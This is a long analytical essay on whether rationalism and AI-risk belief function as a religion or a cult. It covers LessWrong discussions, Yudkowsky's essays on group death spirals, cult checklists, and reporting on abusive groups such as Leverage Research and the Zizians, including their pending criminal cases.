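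That feeling came first on a list of ten parallels that a devout reader posted in the same discussion. Others included AI as God, cryonic freezing as resurrection, uploaded minds as eternal life, the Sequences as holy scripture, and a habit of treating everyone who disagrees as a heretic. The fullest rebuttal came from a user who had criticised cryonics and doubted that AI would improve itself explosively. Other members had voted those comments up, and the user had more than 4,000 karma points. The member with the third-highest score on the site rejected much of Yudkowsky's ethics. The user also pointed out that even cryonics advocates such as Robin Hanson thought it unlikely to work, and asked whether a major religion would promise its followers that "maybe, in a few centuries you might come back".

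The devout reader rightly conceded that only the answers about heretics and scripture addressed the argument. You can't tell much about how a group handles dissent from whether it has gods, and a self-deceiving group would find it hard to reward people for attacking its central forecast. However, a successful dissenter chose the example, and it comes from a website, where nobody loses a job or a home for disagreeing.

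### Calling the critics religious

Transhumanists have also called their critics religious. Around 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov attacked the writers at Futurisms, a blog on transhumanism at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. He approvingly quoted an article's claim that all prominent opponents of transhumanism were religious, and added that they wanted the same immortality he did but hoped to get it "through magic". The blog replied that calling an argument religious or exposing the beliefs behind it does not refute it. None of its writers had appealed to paradise.

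Anissimov admitted in the comments that his post was not a refutation, though he still assumed that his opponents were religious. Yudkowsky challenged them to name a single paper by a critic that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writing, and listed Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Max More and himself as writers who met that standard. The opponents named several papers by their colleague Charles Rubin. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's list with his signature under it and said it needed no comment.

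Rubin argued in The New Atlantis that transhumanism was not a religion. His view carries some weight because he was a persistent critic of transhumanism and had little to gain by giving up a popular insult. He first pointed out that Anissimov had argued both sides. Anissimov had written in April that Christianity and Islam were fundamentally transhumanist, yet he also said that theists who called the Singularity movement religious were merely protecting their own territory. Rubin then argued that biblical religion is about a God who made the world and expects things of people, while transhumanists have no such God and admire pride where the Bible teaches humility. He compared calling one a substitute for the other to offering cola in place of red wine because both are dark and drinkable. If transhumanism looks like a religion, he thought, that is probably because so many people have a "pretty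 degraded conception" of what religion is.

In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), Lincoln Cannon started from the opposite position but agreed that the Singularity is not in itself a religion. He thinks common transhumanist assumptions are compatible with some forms of theism. A reader of Rubin's post doubted that this settled the matter. The reader said the real question was whether transhumanism does for its followers' minds what religion does for believers, and that for many of them it probably does.

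### Proof, perception and toddlers

The most careful version of the charge concerns evidence. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord considered propositions that are "weighty and unseen", such as the claim that the Singularity will arrive within a century. They distinguished three views of what such a belief requires. Rationalism (in the philosophers' sense, unrelated to LessWrong) requires a deductive argument, and in its strong form a proof. Empiricism requires direct perception. Fideism holds that one ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. They found neither proof nor perception to support belief in the Singularity and concluded that its believers were fideists.

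They thought perception even counted against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. In the full chapter, written with Paul Bello and published in 2012, they questioned the premise that human-level AI will eventually exist. They pointed out that if human minds are more powerful than any ordinary computer, for example because they can somehow complete infinitely many steps, then no ordinary computer will ever match them.

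Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the word "Singularity", replied in the same book that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. He said that people who plan for new technology have to imagine several scenarios, choose symptoms and benchmarks for each, and watch for them. He allowed that some of those involved might rely a little on faith rather than reason, since entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less. Anissimov, in a separate reply, saw no reason to think that brains do anything a computer can't, and said that science had already refuted many theories of what makes humans special.

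Vinge had the stronger argument. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid may strike in eighty years has no deductive proof and has not seen the impact, but nobody calls astronomy a faith. The three views leave out the option of giving an uncertain event a probability and changing it as evidence comes in. A LessWrong reader raised another problem in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion of the science-fiction writer's essay on transhumanism's roots in Russian religion: believers would not be fideists even if they had no evidence. On the Bringsjords' own definition, a fideist thinks that evidence is unnecessary, so someone who mistakes bad evidence for good is wrong but not a fideist. Still, the Bringsjords' complaint applies to anyone who was sure of the Singularity in 2011, because the evidence then could not have justified certainty.

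Since the chapter offered its toddler example, language models have begun to hold long conversations with adults. They also easily write programs from mathematical descriptions, a milestone the chapter itself proposed. If the failure of machines to talk was evidence against the Singularity, their success must be evidence for it, though it is far from proof. Selmer Bringsjord had conceded in 1992 that a machine would one day pass for human in conversation, but he gave no date. A contributor to Edge, an online magazine of scientists and writers, made a worse prediction, declaring that no "AI Rapture" was on its way because a Singularity "has no business model" and no powerful group wanted one. Several of the world's largest companies now say openly that they are trying to build superhuman AI, which the comparison to the Rapture did not help the writer foresee.

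### What would change if the answer were yes

The LessWrong post with the yes and no links also gave a third reply, in one sentence. It said that "religion" is a vague word whose boundaries are not worth much argument, and that people should instead ask whether the Singularity hypothesis is plausible and what would follow from it.

The discussion under the post supports the author's point. One participant asked the devout reader what would follow if everyone accepted the ten parallels. The reader answered that transhumanists should stop calling religion irrational, notice that their beliefs biased their view of other people, and keep their teachings out of state schools. Another participant could see only one practical result, that Yudkowsky would qualify for the American tax break on clergy housing.

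The two sides then tried to agree on which predictions were religious. The devout reader thought it was fine to teach that organs might soon be regrown or that human-level AI might be possible, but considered it religion to teach people to expect uploaded minds. Forecasts up to ten years ahead were acceptable. When somebody brought up an essay in which Isaac Asimov laid out three hundred years of space travel, the devout reader accepted that too, admitting a bias in favour of space. They eventually agreed that transhumanism was no more a religion than Confucianism, which the other participant did not consider one, but this did not settle whether AI was dangerous.

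This reply is hard to fault if the charge is about truth, but it fails if the charge is about conduct, and two readers explained why. One said a better question would be whether the hypothesis shares enough with religious ones that organisations devoted to it risk picking up the other habits of religious organisations. This reader's own answer was "not especially". The second was concerned about reputation, arguing that if the danger is real, people with influence have to take it seriously, and they will avoid anything that sounds like the work of cranks, however good the argument.

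Most outsiders can't judge the technical case, so they have to judge the people who make it. It therefore matters a great deal to them whether those people reason like scientists or like religious believers.

### Building a god and living forever

The most searching essay on the subject appeared on LessWrong itself. Its author gives up nearly everything that the defenders had fought for. The beliefs are naturalistic, nobody has to pray for them, and if strong evidence turned up against them, rationalism would require people to drop them. But none of this matters much, the essayist argues, because of what such beliefs do to the people who hold them:

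- A person who expects to help create a nearly all-powerful being, and perhaps to live forever, is thinking about much the same things as a devout Christian who thinks about heaven.
- People don't keep their supernatural beliefs in a separate part of the brain, so similar thoughts should produce similar feelings and similar behaviour.
- So either rationalists alone can contemplate eternal happiness without getting "kind of weird about it", or rationalism will affect its serious followers roughly as religion does.

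The essayist treats religion as a matter of degree. A hockey fan is slightly religious. A 1950s Muscovite who attends party meetings, sings the Internationale, confesses faults in self-criticism and keeps a shrine to Lenin might as well be fully religious, even without any gods. The essayist places rationalism much closer to the Muscovite than to the hockey fan, citing its 226 local groups, several well-funded nonprofits, shared houses and some members' conviction that they are saving the world. The essayist also rejects a favourite defence of rationalists, that they argue about their texts and believers don't, because arguing about texts is a sacred act in Judaism.

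In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász follow the psychologist William James in defining religion by experiences that shape a person's identity, such as a feeling of transcendence or access to hidden knowledge. By that definition, they count transhumanism as a religion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines a 2010 episode in which a LessWrong user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. The idea caused uproar and anxiety on the forum. It resembles Pascal's argument for believing in God just in case, and some atheists evidently took it seriously.

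One commenter on the essay objected that movements look alike because they are all made of people who need to coordinate, whether the cause is veganism or communism. The same commenter argued that nobody needs to write an essay to show that Islam is a religion, so having to write one was a bad sign. The author replied that cults issue far more loud denials than ordinary movements do, but neither of them offered data. Another commenter suspected that the author was describing Californian programmers. If a 35-year-old Brazilian schoolteacher and a 22-year-old English computer science student both read the Sequences and were convinced, but did not come to share the same values, then much of what looks like doctrine would only reflect the backgrounds of the people who joined.

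The essay had given a prominent place to Bayes' rule as something rationalists believe will improve their thinking. The best objection was a factual one, from a commenter who said that hardly any posts on LessWrong apply the rule to evidence. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs the community's workshops, had expected the formula to be important but found from experience that teaching it wasn't. Churches also revise their teaching, but seldom because a lesson failed to help the students. The author answered that Bayes was only a minor part of rationalism and accused the commenter of misreading the essay on purpose.

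A weaker form of the essay's central claim survives all this. The essay doesn't measure anybody's feelings, and its argument would apply to everyone who faces enormous stakes. Officials who planned for nuclear war in 1962 presumably also felt dread, urgency and a sense of mission, and they faced a real threat. The religious quality of the feelings is therefore no evidence that the belief is false, but it is a reason to expect certain dangers whether or not the belief is true. The main danger the essay names, which none of the earlier replies address, is that extraordinary urgency can justify extraordinary demands.

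### The AI messiah

An outsider who has to judge predictions about AI by appearances may look at how similar predictions have turned out. In *The AI messiah*, Ryan Briggs (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. The man says that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare properly and will all die if they don't. Briggs thought that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had this form. He wrote that humanity had heard many such claims, all of them false, and he gave such arguments a weight "very close to zero".

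A rough calculation shows how far this reasoning goes. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen on the next trial when it has happened *s* times in *n*:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in 200 prophecies, about the number of failed dates on Wikipedia's list, the estimated probability that the next one is correct is 1/202, or 0.5%. To raise that to 10%, a believer would need evidence about 22 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. It would be hard for a philosophical argument to provide evidence that strong, but not for a body of technical evidence. The record is also slightly biased against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

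The rule works only if AI belongs on the list, and Briggs's readers disputed that. One compared AI risk instead to the warnings of a physicist in 1942 about atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 about a pandemic, and an Aztec scout in 1519 about strangers in giant boats. The Aztec rulers could have said, correctly, that their priests' predictions had always failed. These examples show that a small group with better technology can destroy a large society. But the reader had picked them because they came true, the same mistake that Yudkowsky's readers found in his argument about absurd predictions. The atomic bomb also has not caused the extinction that the imaginary physicist feared. Briggs replied that he meant only claims about a godlike being who brings paradise or death. He later added that people raised in Christian cultures may simply use messianic language when they talk about AI,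 and that this is no reason to be complacent about it.

Another reader changed the story so that the man could show that prayers to his god already worked, that anyone could learn them, that companies had made billions from industrial prayer, and that the prayers grew more effective every year. In that case, it would be foolish to ignore him. This is the best short answer to Briggs, and it has become stronger since 2022 as AI has improved. But it supports the claim that something powerful is coming much better than the claim that it will kill everyone.

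A reader who was building a career in AI safety gave a different answer, based on how people in the community reason. Most of us have heard persuasive arguments for false conclusions, and we sensibly learn to be wary of such arguments. Anyone who gives up that caution needs a way of thinking that finds the truth more often than usual. This reader believed that the community had one, and credited its attention to calibration, its long discussions, its encouragement of sceptics and its practice of inviting people to attack its ideas. The reader thought the community clearly reasoned better than most millenarians, people who expect an imminent transformation of the world.

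Millenarians would say the same of themselves, and Camping had worked out his date by arithmetic. One participant in the discussion had asked effective altruists why they thought AI was such a large risk, and among the first things they mentioned was that a lot of smart people were worried. If most members believe because others do, a thousand believers may be no stronger evidence than the few dozen who checked. Another participant expected this to get worse as the cause grew and began to attract people through money, conformity and the authority of its leaders. The reader who had praised the community's thinking shared the worry, and thought there was probably more than a 10% chance that the community would become much worse at reaching correct conclusions.

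That reader also recommended that members write down the argument for AI risk step by step and mark every step they accept only because, say, Nick Bostrom does. They could go on believing it, but they and anyone else who asked to see the page could tell from the marks how much of their confidence depends on trusting other people.

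## Yudkowsky's warnings about cults and the use of cult checklists

In December 2007, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky posted a series of essays on Overcoming Bias about how ordinary groups become cultish. They offered a theory of how a community gets worse at reasoning, which some rationalists fear will happen to theirs. He later collected the essays in *Death Spirals* (2017), as a guide to hazards that people must overcome to get the full benefit of rationalist communities.

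One of the essays, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, begins with a story by Cade Metz, then at The Register. Metz alleged that Wikipedia's top administrators kept a secret mailing list, had become obsessed with banning their critics, and had even banned a productive user because one administrator took the productivity as a sign of spying. Yudkowsky thinks that ordinary human nature is enough to explain the story, if it is true, without supposing that some moral flaw draws people to cataloguing the world's knowledge. People favour their own side and look up to leaders even when they believe in something good.

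Yudkowsky treats cultishness as the default for any group with an unusual goal, whether the goal is good, bad or silly. A group has to keep working to resist it, just as a house stays cooler than the street only while the air conditioner runs. Calling the cause "rationality" helps no more than hanging a sign that says "Cold!" on the house. The novelist Ayn Rand's followers rallied to reason and objective reality, but in his view they still became half-cultish. He also wants people to ask how cultish a group is and in what respects, much as engineers measure how much energy an engine wastes. These questions apply even to science, where one can ask whether journals favour famous authors and whether hiding authors' names from reviewers helps.

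Yudkowsky's argument rests on an analogy with entropy. One reader pointed out that the analogy holds only if there are more possible cultish groups than sane ones, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought so, but he gave no count. The theory is also hard to test, because whenever a group stays sane, a believer can say that its members must have been making an effort to stay that way. Making that effort is still a sensible precaution, even for people who don't believe that most groups become cultish.

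### Praise that breeds praise

In *Affective Death Spirals* (2007), Yudkowsky starts from the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. An attractive person seems more honest, which perhaps makes them seem more attractive still, but the effect weakens with each round and dies out. The feedback can be stronger for a cause that promises to save the world. He imagines a communist who sees the wisdom of Marx in every McDonald's hamburger and every missed promotion. Each explanation makes the theory seem better confirmed, which feels good, so the communist looks for something else to explain.

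Yudkowsky compares this to uranium atoms splitting one another. LessWrong defines the spiral on its wiki as a process in which each compliment leads, on average, to more than one further compliment. Write *k* for that average. If *k* is below 1, a single compliment grows into a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. These figures are only illustrative, since Yudkowsky meant the comparison as a metaphor and gave no way to measure *k* in a political party or a blog. But they show why a little doubt might matter: a group that lowers *k* from 0.95 to 0.9 by checking claims slightly more carefully halves its total. They also show why a spiral is hard to spot early. After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are 3.4 and 4.6, which an observer could easily confuse, but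 after twenty rounds they are about 9 and 64.

A reader reminded Yudkowsky that some admired things really are great. Penicillin deserved many compliments, and all of them would count in the formula. The amount of praise therefore proves little unless one knows whether anyone checked the individual claims.

Asterisk writes that the Sequences implicitly promise an art of thinking that will solve your problems, make you successful and happy, and put you among the few who shape humanity's future, but that this promise is false. Several of its interviewees said that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, though Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running one. The Sequences also include his essays on death spirals, so readers encounter the warning along with the promise.

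### When the doubters leave

A group can also become more fervent without anyone in it changing their mind. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (7 December 2007), Yudkowsky asks why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails or a founder is disgraced. He suggests that the doubters leave first, so the members who remain are more fanatical on average. Physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms in a similar way, by letting the fastest ones escape. Those atoms carry off more than their share of the energy, which leaves the rest colder on average. The usual explanation for the cults' behavior is that people who have given away their property can't bear to admit they were wrong.

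Suppose, again only as an illustration, that eight members of a group are 90% sure of its doctrine and two are 30% sure. The average is (8 × 90 + 2 × 30) / 10, or 78%. When the two doubters go, it rises to 90%. In general,

rise in the average = share who leave × (average of those who stay − average of those who leave)

which here is 0.2 × 60, or 12 points. Yudkowsky expects a second effect on top of this one. The doubters had been acting as a brake, and once they are gone the remaining members hear only one side, so individuals may become more extreme too.

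Yudkowsky's best example is a transhumanist mailing list he was on. A small group of social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved substantially to the left. He also thinks that the followers who stayed with Rand after the scandal over her affair with Nathaniel Branden were the ones who really believed in her. Another of his examples, a flying-saucer group, is now in doubt because the group dissolved, according to archival research that Jacobine (2025) shared in *Debunking ‘When Prophecy Fails’*.

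A LessWrong member tested the idea on a harder case in *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, a 2011 post. Warren Jeffs, the imprisoned leader of a polygamous sect that had split from the Mormon church, had reportedly forbidden his followers to have sex until his prison walls crumbled. Only about 1% of the members had left, which the poster thought too few for the loss of moderates to explain the change by shifting the average. The arithmetic supports this, since even if those who left believed nothing and everyone else believed everything, their departure would raise the average by only one point on a 100-point scale. Losing a few open dissenters may still have a larger effect, because they make milder disagreement look respectable. But Jeffs's power over his followers could explain their obedience just as well.

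### What outsiders can check

*[SEQ RERUN] Resist the Happy Death Spiral*, part of a 2011 project in which LessWrong readers revisited Yudkowsky's essays, summarizes his remedies for a death spiral. He tells people to split the great idea into parts, treat each extra claim in its favour as one more thing that needs proof, and think about causes rather than feelings. He also tells them to stop rehearsing the evidence they already have and not to take pleasure in a claim just because nobody can disprove it. He doesn't want them to stop admiring things or to hunt for faults until they feel miserable.

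The advice to split the idea had come from a reader, Stuart Armstrong. He said that a Marxist should judge Marx's theories of value, wages, class politics and the final state of mankind separately, so that the truth of one does not make the others seem true. Another reader objected that physics can't be split this way, because the evidence for one part often makes sense only in light of the rest. The usual rationalist beliefs are easier to separate. A person can accept Bayes' rule and doubt that AI will kill everyone, or fear AI and think that freezing the dead is a waste of money. An outsider can look for people who accept only some of these beliefs, such as the cryonics critic with more than 4,000 karma points. If nearly everybody held the whole set, it would be a bad sign, but a weak one, because people with similar tastes may simply have joined the same website.

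An outsider can also observe how a group treats dissenters. Yudkowsky advises waiting until well after an expulsion seems justified, because once the oddest member has gone, the next oddest takes their place. Anyone can count the bans on a public forum, but it is much harder to find out who lost a job or a room in a shared house. He allows exceptions for trolls, spam and people who know too little for a technical discussion. Every forum needs some such rule but can abuse it by calling its critics trolls. He admitted that his own theory of moderation "may not have served me too well in practice". One reader pointed to American intelligence agencies, which had set up "red teams" to find weaknesses in their 2007 report on Iran's nuclear programme. Assigning people to dissent means that criticism doesn't depend on a doubter having the nerve to speak.

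The remaining remedy is to refuse to applaud a bad argument, even one for the right conclusion. *[SEQ RERUN] Uncritical Supercriticality* summarises Yudkowsky's view that thinking any argument for a favourite idea must be right is among the most dangerous human mistakes. He also laid down an absolute rule that nobody may answer an argument with violence. Of all his advice, refusing to applaud bad arguments is the most useful to an observer, because members who correct their friends' bad arguments for AI doom do it in public and annoy people whose good opinion they want. An observer cannot see whether someone privately enjoys an unproven claim, and it is probably not very clear to that person either.

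Readers immediately saw that a group could fake its efforts to avoid becoming a cult. One asked for a "cultometer" and wondered how to tell the sound of a machine that cools a cult from a recording of that machine. Another thought that a group publicly committed to reason was in a better position than most, because critics could hold it to that standard. Someone replied that the group could redefine rationality to exclude its critics' methods.

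### The demand for reassurance

The last essay in the series, *Cultish Countercultishness*, is about people who nervously ask, "This isn't a cult, is it?" Yudkowsky thinks they are looking for an essence, as if cults differed from other groups the way cats differ from dogs. In online arguments, accusers call a group a cult because it has one trait on a list of cult characteristics, and defenders deny it because the group lacks another. But many of the listed traits, such as a hierarchy or a habit of suspecting critics' motives, are also found in corporations and political parties, and a group with two of ten traits need not have the other eight.

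Yudkowsky worries more about members who successfully defend their group against the charge that it is a cult. A member reads that cults deprive people of sleep, notices that their own group doesn't, and feels relieved. That member will then stop making the effort that keeps a group sane, and will be reluctant to notice small signs of trouble because each one would reopen the question. He makes an exception for conduct such as depriving people of sleep or threatening dissenters with beatings. He sees no legitimate reason for a group to do either, and anyone who sees this happening knows not to join, whether or not "cult" is the right word for the group.

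Yudkowsky suspected that most nervousness about cults is a fear of looking odd to one's friends. People ask whether cryonics is a cult, he says, in a tone they would never use about a political rally. Survey data only partly support him. *What makes something a cult?*, a report by Travis M. for the reasoning website Clearer Thinking, found that people who rate groups as cult-like pay most attention to control, isolation and the suppression of outside information. Strange practices and unusual predictions mattered less, and the best single predictor was whether a group discouraged its members from looking at other sources. People may be more careful when filling in a survey than when reacting to cryonics, so both could be right. Still, the public's idea of a cult seems to be better than Yudkowsky assumed.

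He also saw that he could not answer the question himself. A real guru would write a persuasive essay on why his group was not a cult, and nervous followers would be eager to accept it. So he tells readers to look at how the group reasons and decide for themselves. This advice is honest but hard for a newcomer to follow, and harder for someone already deep in a death spiral. It also barely covers money, housing or sex, which a prospective housemate in Berkeley might reasonably care about more than how people argue. Former members know about those things, and a list of warning signs provides good questions to ask them.

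### Keeping "cult" out of the search results

By 2012 Google was suggesting "less wrong cult" to people who typed the site's name and the letter c. In *Cult impressions of Less Wrong*, a member asked for easy ways to fix this and said his post was mostly about how to "optimize appearances". He proposed rewriting the site's introductory pages, one of which told newcomers that some people considered the Sequences the most important work they had ever read.

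The code word "phyg" came from the same concern. According to LessWrong, members feared the site would rank highly in searches for "cult", so they recommended writing "phyg" instead. Some members thought a secret spelling meant to fool search engines was itself rather cultish, while others said every organisation looks after its image. The second group had a point, and anyone could still read the discussions. But the word was worthless as an answer to the charge, because a healthy group would want to stay out of those search results as much as an unhealthy one.

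The best parts of the 2012 discussion were not about appearances. One member was sick of the subject, thought that raising it did active harm, and blamed the cult essays for linking the two words in people's minds. Yudkowsky had warned about this reluctance to discuss the subject. Another member used Yudkowsky's own vocabulary against him, saying that more and more readers seemed to think they had a moral duty to sacrifice their lives to building friendly AI, meaning AI with safe goals, and that this was a happy death spiral. The member said Yudkowsky should have run away screaming from the first such person but seemed to be fine with it.

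The same member suggested that if LessWrong's lessons made few people more successful in everyday life but converted many to the cause of friendly AI, the site was probably teaching something other than rationality. Vladimir Nesov, another member, replied that whether the lessons work is a separate question from whether they are designed to change people's goals. That is true, but this is still a good test because the members can't simply choose the result. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, offered a small piece of evidence. He had stayed at the Singularity Institute's house for about a week and found that his values shifted just from being around more altruistic people, though most of the effect wore off after he left.

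A self-deceiving group could easily publish warnings like Yudkowsky's. It would be less likely to let members use those warnings against its founder on his own website. LessWrong did allow this, which counts in its favour, though it would count for more if the complaint had led to a change.

### Ten warning signs

In 2025 a LessWrong member answered Metz's article on Lighthaven by checking the community against a cult checklist, which Yudkowsky had advised against. To avoid suspicion of picking a convenient list, the member used the first list of "warning signs of a cult" that Google returned, which had ten items. The member wrote that the community had no absolute authority because it had no leadership to obey, and that every rationalist the member had met disagreed with Yudkowsky about something. The member added that effective altruists had paid people to criticise them, and that people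 who left could call themselves "post-rationalists" and keep their friends. The member conceded one item, that followers never feel "good enough", because many rationalists feel guilty for not being rational enough and many effective altruists for not doing enough good.

The member seems to have misread the seventh item, which asks whether books, articles or other records document abuses by the group or its leader. The member took this to mean complaints about abuses against the group, and answered that rationalists don't dwell on how critics treat them. The item does apply, since former participants have published accounts of harm in groups connected with the community, some of them on LessWrong. On the sixth item, abuse, the member acknowledged cases of sexual harassment but "confidently" denied any pattern or cover-up. The member gave no figures, and one person who is happy in the group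 would find it hard to know whether there was a pattern or cover-up.

The best reply was a parody in which a commenter, writing as a believer, applied the same list to Mormonism. The commenter wrote that Mormons hold an annual vote of confidence in their leaders, love questions and have a guide to help young people ask them. Their fear of persecution is reasonable, the commenter argued, because Missouri once issued an order to exterminate them. The commenter added that Mormons admit their prophets make mistakes, though they may take a few decades to notice them. The commenter thought that Mormonism, described this way, showed one or two of the signs, about the same as the rationalists.

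A low score from an insider is very weak evidence, because almost any sincere member of almost any group could produce one. The answers still differ in ways an outsider can check. The imaginary Mormon says no one has a good reason to leave, because the church has the truth, while the rationalist says some people do and points to friendly ex-members. A researcher could interview people who left each group and find out which of them lost their friends.

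Other readers argued about whether the discussion was itself a sign of health. A newcomer found the post so thorough that it seemed defensive, and suggested that admitting more would have been more convincing. Another reader noted that people had voted this criticism up, which they wouldn't expect in a typical cult. A third, who had grown up in a religion they regarded as a medium-strength cult, argued that a group might vote up a critic to look normal. Their religion had, for the same reason, taught its evangelists to listen patiently to other people's doubts while never having any themselves.

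### Hidden inconsistencies

Another member then wrote *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult*, which replaced the checklist with a definition. It defines a cult as an ideology that wins support by "anti-epistemology", which here means hiding its inconsistencies from its members. If mathematicians found a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, they would replace the axioms. The Mormon church, by contrast, glosses over the passage of its scripture that calls polygamy an everlasting covenant, and steers doubters towards prayer and church leaders.

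The author's main example from LessWrong is its voting system, in which established users' votes count for more. Users become established partly by agreeing with the community, so the community's existing opinions get extra weight. In a made-up example, if ten newcomers with one point each like a post and three veterans with five points each dislike it, the post ends up at minus five. The author says that arguments for selfishness disappear this way, and that members meet effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, mainly through rebuttals. The author could make a good case for slowing AI down but hardly knew the arguments for speeding it up. If people whose posts sink also tend to leave, the voting system would produce evaporative cooling without anyone being banned.

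The author does not think anybody intended this. Weighted votes were meant to improve the quality of what people read, and the author considers the system better than the alternatives. When a commenter objected that calling rationality a cult was mostly a game of semantics, the author replied that scores would help and gave rationalism 5 out of 10, Mormonism 9 and mathematics 0, joking that the numbers were completely random.

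Commenters quickly pointed out that the definition would also make Safeway a cult, since the supermarket promotes itself with claims that don't bear close inspection. The author accepted this and said that the size of the effect matters. A misleading supermarket might cost a customer $20, while a misleading philosophy of giving might cost a believer 20% of their wealth. That is sensible, but it means that the word "cult" in the title adds very little. The author also claimed that anyone who went round an effective altruism conference doubting the value of AI safety research would hear every attendee argue back. One reader said that this sounded false and asked whether the author had tried it.

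Neither side adequately addressed the complaint about voting. One commenter noted that weighted votes may also bury bad arguments that would have misled people, and that either claim needs evidence. LessWrong could gather evidence by hiding the names and scores on a sample of posts, counting every vote equally, and checking whether dissenting posts do better than they do now. In 2007, Yudkowsky asked a similar question about blind review at scientific journals.

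## Abusive groups that formed inside the community

Rationalists have started or joined several small groups that seriously harmed their members, and members of one now face murder charges. These groups are the hardest test of Yudkowsky's warnings about cults. Many of their members had come to the community through the Sequences, which include the warnings, so reading about death spirals should have protected them if it works.

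Ozy Brennan investigated the groups for Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, thinks some of them did no harm, and focuses on three.

Leverage Research, an independent organisation founded by Geoff Anders in 2011, tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together and mostly dated and made friends inside the group. Many came to believe in the occult, and before Leverage broke up in 2019, its factions were fighting one another with rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert, and drew part of its worldview from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Asterisk describes its leader, Brent Dill, as an alleged rapist. One interviewee also said people were coerced into taking drugs.

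The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Outsiders named them after the blogger Ziz LaSota. The authorities call LaSota their apparent leader. LaSota's lawyers reject the words "Zizian" and "cult", according to Click2Houston's *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review* (2026).

### The criminal cases

Investigators link the Zizians to six deaths, including those of two members. In February 2026, seven members were awaiting trial in jails in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The table gives the latest known status of each case involving a death.

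| Event | Who died | Accused | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord in California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Awaiting trial in February 2026; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
| Shooting at a house in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, for first-degree murder | Prosecutor announced charges in June 2026; she had earlier denied any part in it |
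| Killing of the same landlord, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in September 2026 and could face the death penalty |

The Pennsylvania prosecutor says he is certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, but he does not claim to know who shot them and has not identified her alleged accomplices (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*).

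The Vermont case has moved slowly. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that a hearing in late September was the first in more than a year, and that the judge told both sides she would now supervise their exchange of evidence. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official story. Elder-Connors (2026), in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, reports their claim that agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" while knowing that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa. The lawyers also question whether the officers' accounts are accurate and candid, Keays (2026) reported a week later in *‘Substantial concerns’*.

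LaSota's charges in Maryland concern guns, drugs and trespassing, not the killings. A grand jury indicted her for possessing firearms while a fugitive, according to *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland. Fenton (2026) reported in November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she will represent herself in that case.

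Brennan's article states some of these accusations as facts, including that the Zizians stabbed their landlord with a katana. Any theory of why the Zizians turned violent therefore depends partly on accusations that no jury had ruled on when Brennan wrote, and that some of the defendants deny.

### Ten interviews

Brennan spoke to ten people who had been associated with groups of this kind, including all three above, and to others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. An outside reporter would have learned much less from them, but friends may also hold back criticism of one another. Brennan did not interview people from abusive groups outside the community, so the article can't show which findings are specific to rationalists. The evidence on the Zizians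 is the weakest because the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of its inner life speculative.

Brennan found that people who believe the Sequences' implicit promise to teach an art that makes people exceptional often arrive wanting a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and give them a part in saving humanity. They find ordinary people, and techniques they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some keep looking for the authority. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that such rationalists do hand over their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

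Many of those who ended up in bad groups were mentally ill, unemployed or close to homeless. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, said two people can have opposite experiences of the same organisation, largely because one felt secure enough to push back or leave.

Need and belief can't be the whole explanation, because Mike Blume had both. He was depressed, lonely and out of work when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. His housemates helped him learn useful skills. He is now a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health.

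### Whether the beliefs did the damage

Scholars of abusive groups often treat doctrine as secondary and attribute control over members mainly to threats, lost sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs caused more of the harm in their groups.

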